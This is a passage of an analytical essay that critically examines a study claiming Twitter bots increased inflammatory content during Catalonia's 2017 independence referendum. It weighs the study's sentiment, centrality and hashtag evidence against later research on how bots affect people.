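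The two institutions behind the study emphasized slightly different findings. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón said the results "cast doubts on the ability of bots to dominate information flows", but warned that bots might have more success at hijacking hashtags or gaming the platform's ranking of posts. *Surprise* (2021), from De Domenico's institute, FBK, gave equal weight to the finding that bots attracted more attention than human accounts.

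### Why the two rankings differ

The 2018 study found that humans were more central than bots, while the 2021 study found bots slightly more central. The studies used different classifiers, networks and measures of centrality. The earlier one used PageRank among 12,000 closely connected users, and the later one used retweets received in a much larger retweet network.

The treatment of verified accounts may matter most. Ferrara's classifier used verification as a sign that an account was human, so the human average in 2018 probably included most of the politicians and newspapers. If ordinary people and bots had the same PageRank, but 2% of the humans were well-known accounts with 41 times as much, the human average would still be 1.8 times the bot average.

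The Italian election study shows the opposite effect, because whichever category contains the famous accounts tends to look central. Its classifier labelled many newspapers and politicians as bots. Nine out of ten hubs were labelled as bots, and accounts with that label were almost twice as central as those labelled human.

The 2021 results therefore don't contradict the 1.8 ratio, but they undermine the idea that bots were at the edge of a conversation among ordinary people. They also don't rule out that bots favoured influential accounts, since González-Bailón and De Domenico did not test that directly. Their result for news outlets is what we would expect if bots and humans were retweeting the same popular sources, but it covers only 73 outlets, and bots could have responded differently to the referendum campaign's activists and politicians. Their data and code are in a public archive,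 so another researcher could probably check whether bots concentrated their retweets on the biggest hubs more than humans did.

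## Did bots spread inflammatory content and worsen the conflict?

Bots that only copied popular posts could still have done harm if those posts were inflammatory and the bots spread them to more people. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico looked for inflammatory content by examining the tone of posts and which hashtags appeared together.

### The mood around voting day

Stella and colleagues gave each post a sentiment score, which rates its wording from negative to positive, with zero as neutral. They averaged the scores separately for interactions among humans, among bots, from bots to humans and from humans to bots.

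The average sentiment of interactions among humans was positive and rising until 30 September. It fell sharply from midnight on 1 October, was lowest around midday and then moved back towards neutral. Interactions from bots to humans followed a similar pattern. Interactions directed at bots, from humans or other bots, stayed close to neutral and had no clear trend.

The police operation is the obvious explanation for the fall. Human Rights Watch (2017) investigated three places in Catalonia after the vote and found that police had at times used excessive force in all of them. Stella and colleagues' preprint gives three examples of negative posts, all about the police. One, about injured demonstrators and a protest against the Civil Guard, scored −0.43. The other two, about police violence against demonstrators, scored −0.27 and −0.29. Plain reports of police injuring people also score low,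 so a low score doesn't mean that a post was abusive or misleading.

The timing looks slightly odd, because police did not reach any polling station until well after midnight. Stella and colleagues add that the negative posts appeared at about 1 a.m. but began to spread only after 7 a.m. Twitter records times in UTC, which was two hours behind Catalan time that day. If the researchers did not convert the times, the spread began at about 9 a.m. local time, when the polls opened.

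### Whose words were negative?

Bots mainly retweeted people, so most of the bots' sentiment scores reflect what those people wrote. The table groups the paper's retweet results by who wrote the original tweet.

| Retweet | Author of the words | Average tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human retweets human | Human | Positive, then a sharp fall on 1 October |
| Bot retweets human | Human | Positive, then a sharp fall on 1 October |
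| Human retweets bot | Bot | Near neutral, no clear trend |
| Bot retweets bot | Bot | Near neutral, no clear trend |

The average sentiment of retweeted posts fell sharply on voting day if humans had written them but barely changed if bots had, regardless of who retweeted them. If bots had been producing the anger, we would expect nearly the opposite. An average near zero can hide a mixture of very positive and very negative posts, and this one excludes bot posts that nobody retweeted. Still, Stella and colleagues do not use this result to question their claim. They conclude only that events had little influence on interactions directed at bots, then focus on those directed at humans.

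Mentions are a better place to look for provocation than retweets, because a bot that mentions someone may be using its own words. The tone of mentions changed in broadly the same way as the tone of retweets, so some bots may well have sent people negative messages on 1 October, as many humans did.

In the two halves of the core network, interactions were negative on average in group 1 and positive in group 2, both among humans and from bots to humans. Stella and colleagues tested whether these scores differed from neutral, but the claim that bots made the mood worse requires testing whether bots were more negative than the humans around them. Bots that matched each group's mood could have been amplifying what people there were already writing.

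### How hashtags gave the camps their names

Stella and colleagues had so far identified the groups only by number. To find out what the groups stood for, they built a network of each group's hashtags and linked any two that appeared together in at least one tweet.

Group 1 used 8,451 different hashtags, with 29,694 links between them, and group 2 used 7,107, with 23,644 links. The groups shared 4,132 hashtags. Stella and colleagues ranked hashtags in each network by how many others they appeared with, how often they did so, and how few steps separated them from the rest of the network. They then looked for hashtags that were important in one group and marginal in the other.

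Only group 1 linked independence with ideas such as dictatorship and police violence, so Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico called it the Independentists and group 2 the Constitutionalists. The name for group 1 is convincing, but the name for group 2 would be better supported if it were based on hashtags that opponents of independence used. Aparici, García-Marín and Rincón-Manzano (2019), in *Noticias falsas, bulos y trending topics*, sorted 80 hashtags from the Catalan crisis by political side. Their list for Spanish unity includes #EspañaSaleALaCalle ("Spain takes to the streets") and #APorEllos ("go get them").

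The search terms Stella and colleagues used may also have left out many opponents. The seven terms included Catalonia's name in Catalan, English and Italian, but not #Cataluña, the Spanish spelling. They also included #votarem ("we will vote"), which Aparici and colleagues classify as a pro-independence hashtag, but no slogan from the other side. Opponents who used a neutral term such as #referendum or #1O could still appear in the data, but they may not have been typical of their camp.

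### "They are beasts"

The most serious claim about content is that the negative associations in group 1 came only from bots. If so, bots were adding negativity that human supporters of independence were not expressing.

Stella and colleagues contradict this in the caption to their figure of the hashtag networks, where they write that only the concepts related to #sonunesbesties (Catalan for "they are beasts") came from bots alone. Both humans and bots contributed to the other hashtag networks in the figure. The caption and the main text can both be right only if "negative associations" means the ones around #sonunesbesties.

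The caption's claim is easier to believe. Aparici and colleagues list #HolaDictadura ("hello dictatorship") and #EnFrancoland, a reference to the dictator Francisco Franco, among the pro-independence hashtags. Bots may have helped such hashtags spread, but the talk of dictatorship came from the movement itself.

The evidence for content that came only from bots is therefore a single hashtag, #sonunesbesties, and it is fragile. One tweet is enough to link two hashtags, and a tweet with ten hashtags creates 45 links, so a few tweets with many hashtags can produce a cluster of associations. If only a few accounts used #sonunesbesties, wrongly labelling a few people as bots could also make it look exclusive to bots.

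It is also unclear who the "beasts" in the hashtag were. The paper places the hashtag among associations that include blame for police violence, which suggests that it was aimed at the police. *How Twitter Bots Help Fuel Political Feuds*, a March 2018 Scientific American article based partly on an interview with Ferrara, suggests instead that it was aimed at supporters of independence. According to the article, bots appeared en masse to harass these supporters and repeatedly tweeted negative comments at prominent ones, some with this hashtag.

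The police are the more likely target. The hashtag is in Catalan and belonged to the pro-independence network, where many people were angry about police beating voters. The two descriptions may even refer to the same posts, since someone who writes "they are beasts" about the police and mentions a Catalan politician is tweeting at that politician but not harassing them. A few example posts would probably show whether bots attacked the independence movement or spread its anger at the Spanish state, which would be very different campaigns.

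### Amplification and exposure

For the PNAS version, Stella and colleagues also classified 2,413 tweets by hand and found that bots mainly passed on news headlines from hubs. This fits the sentiment results well and is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots wrote inflammatory material. On 1 October, an account that automatically shared headlines about Catalonia would have shared many about police violence, whatever its owner wanted.

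Other evidence points to amplification. In September, after the Spanish government housed Civil Guard officers in Barcelona's port on a ship with a picture of the cartoon bird Tweety, people used a hashtag and memes to accuse the government of muzzling democracy. DFRLab found that bots partly drove the hashtag. Twitter later removed 130 accounts that it linked directly to the Republican Left of Catalonia, a pro-independence party. DFRLab's *Catalonia Twitter Takedown* reports that Twitter accused the accounts of spreading referendum content to influence the conversation artificially. Some of the artificial promotion of independence therefore probably came from the independence movement itself.

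Amplification can still do harm. A true report of police violence can make people angry, and thousands of automated retweets could show it to people who would otherwise have missed it. This is the most plausible version of the claim that bots increased exposure to inflammatory content.

But Stella and colleagues had no record of what users saw, and retweet counts are a poor substitute. A retweet mainly reaches the followers of the account that makes it, and Ferrara's earlier work suggested that political bots tend to have few followers. Ten thousand retweets from accounts that nobody follows might add very little to a post's audience directly, though they could still help by making the post look popular or pushing it up Twitter's rankings. Without data on followers or views, the size of the increase in audience is unknown.

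There is even less evidence that bots worsened the conflict. To show that they did, researchers would need to find that people who had contact with bots became more hostile than similar people who had none. Stella and colleagues nevertheless warned in the preprint that bots made a "dangerous contribution" to spreading violence from online platforms to the real world. On 1 October, the clearest connection was in the opposite direction, from violence in the streets to online posts about it.

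### Press coverage and later citations

Months before PNAS accepted the paper, Ferrara said of the bots' negative comments, "We believe that helped to polarize this conversation even more." He was speaking to Scientific American. According to its article, researchers did not yet know whether large numbers of automated tweets could sway policies or elections.

The University of Southern California was less cautious in its press release of November 2018, *Bots actually target and pursue individual influencers*. The release describes the research as a look at "social hacking" that can increase violent commentary and affect voting behaviour, although the study contains no data on how anyone voted. It also lists as a finding that bots tend to generate negative content to polarize influential people, but the hand coding found that they mainly shared other people's headlines. In the release, Ferrara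 called for "regulation, laws and incentives" to force social media companies to regulate their platforms. The study provides little support for such laws because it doesn't measure the harm they would prevent, though there may be good reasons for them.

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counts more than 340 works that cite the paper, and some treat its conclusion as established. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the Covid-19 pandemic, states that bots "increased the exposure of negative and inflammatory content", almost repeating the Catalan paper's title. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, the Extinction Rebellion study, cites the paper, among other sources, for the statement that bots often make extreme views more visible. Neither passage mentions that Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico inferred exposure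 from posts and retweets.

### What happens to people who meet bots?

A few researchers have tried to measure effects on people directly. Bail and colleagues surveyed American Twitter users in autumn 2017 and followed them over time. They knew which participants had interacted with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with links to the government, when the public didn't know who ran them. According to the summary in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they found no evidence that these interactions had substantially changed any of six political attitudes and behaviours. They suggested that the Russian accounts had mostly reached people who were already polarized.

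The same explanation could apply to Catalonia. The closely connected users in the core network were probably more committed than most voters, so few of them may have been open to persuasion by bots. The comparison is loose, because people ran many of the Russian accounts by hand and the American survey took place outside an acute crisis. The same summary also describes a working paper that found that people changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian accounts contacted them, a result it presents as a correlation.

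The Extinction Rebellion study is closer to the Catalan case because it concerns a protest movement. Linda Li, Orsolya Vásárhelyi and Balázs Vedres compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot in late 2019 with 184 who had not. They matched the two groups on figures from their profiles, such as numbers of posts and followers, and tracked both for 30 days before and after the first contact. They estimated the effect of a bot encounter as

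$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{met a bot}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{matched}}.$$

Subtracting the matched group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as bad news about the climate.

People's posts became more negative after they interacted with a bot, compared with those of the matched group. The change was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests and was not significant among opponents. Contact with bots posing as grassroots political supporters led people to tweet more, by roughly one extra tweet for every two encounters, while contact with other bots led them to tweet less. But support for the movement did not change. Among people who had interacted with a bot, 9% moved towards neutrality, compared with 10% of the matched group.

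This is the best available support for the idea that bots can make a movement's mood more negative. If the same effect occurred in Catalonia, it would have mainly affected the Independentists, because almost all human-to-bot interactions in the core network took place in their camp. An important weakness of the study is that people chose to answer the bots, and someone who is getting angrier may be more likely to reply to a provocative stranger. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but the result for sentiment was borderline (p = 0.076, where a value below 0.05 would have indicated a difference).

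They also tested whether bots or humans led during four bursts of activity. The number of bot tweets helped to predict the number of human tweets shortly afterwards in three of the four. But human sentiment helped to predict bot sentiment in three bursts, while the reverse was true in only one. Stella and colleagues did not run such a test, but if Catalonia was similar, the bots' negative sentiment on 1 October mostly reflected that of humans.

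The same three researchers then looked for a different kind of harm. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied retweets during the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They took 92,078 closely connected accounts from the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June 2020 and looked at the same accounts again in early September. For 3,291 people, they measured how many of each person's human contacts were also connected to one another. If a person has $k$ human contacts with $e$ links among them, the measure is

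$$C = \frac{2e}{k(k-1)},$$

which is 1 if all the contacts are connected and 0 if none are.

The more links a person's contacts had to bots in June, the more this measure tended to fall by September. People whose contacts had no links to bots became, on average, more closely knit. The researchers found a similar pattern in whole communities, and in both cases the declines were concentrated among supporters of the movement.

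Li and colleagues write that bots "appear to corrode the relational fabric itself", but the study is observational and other explanations are possible. Groups that were unusually close at the height of the protests had more closeness to lose afterwards. If those groups also attracted more bots, the same pattern would appear even if the bots had no effect. The main models control for closeness in May, before the protests, rather than at its peak in June.

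If the finding holds up, bots might weaken a movement by loosening the ties among its supporters, without making them angrier at their opponents. The Catalan paper did not consider this kind of harm. Testing for it in Catalonia would require data on networks from before and well after the vote, but the paper's posts cover only 12 days.
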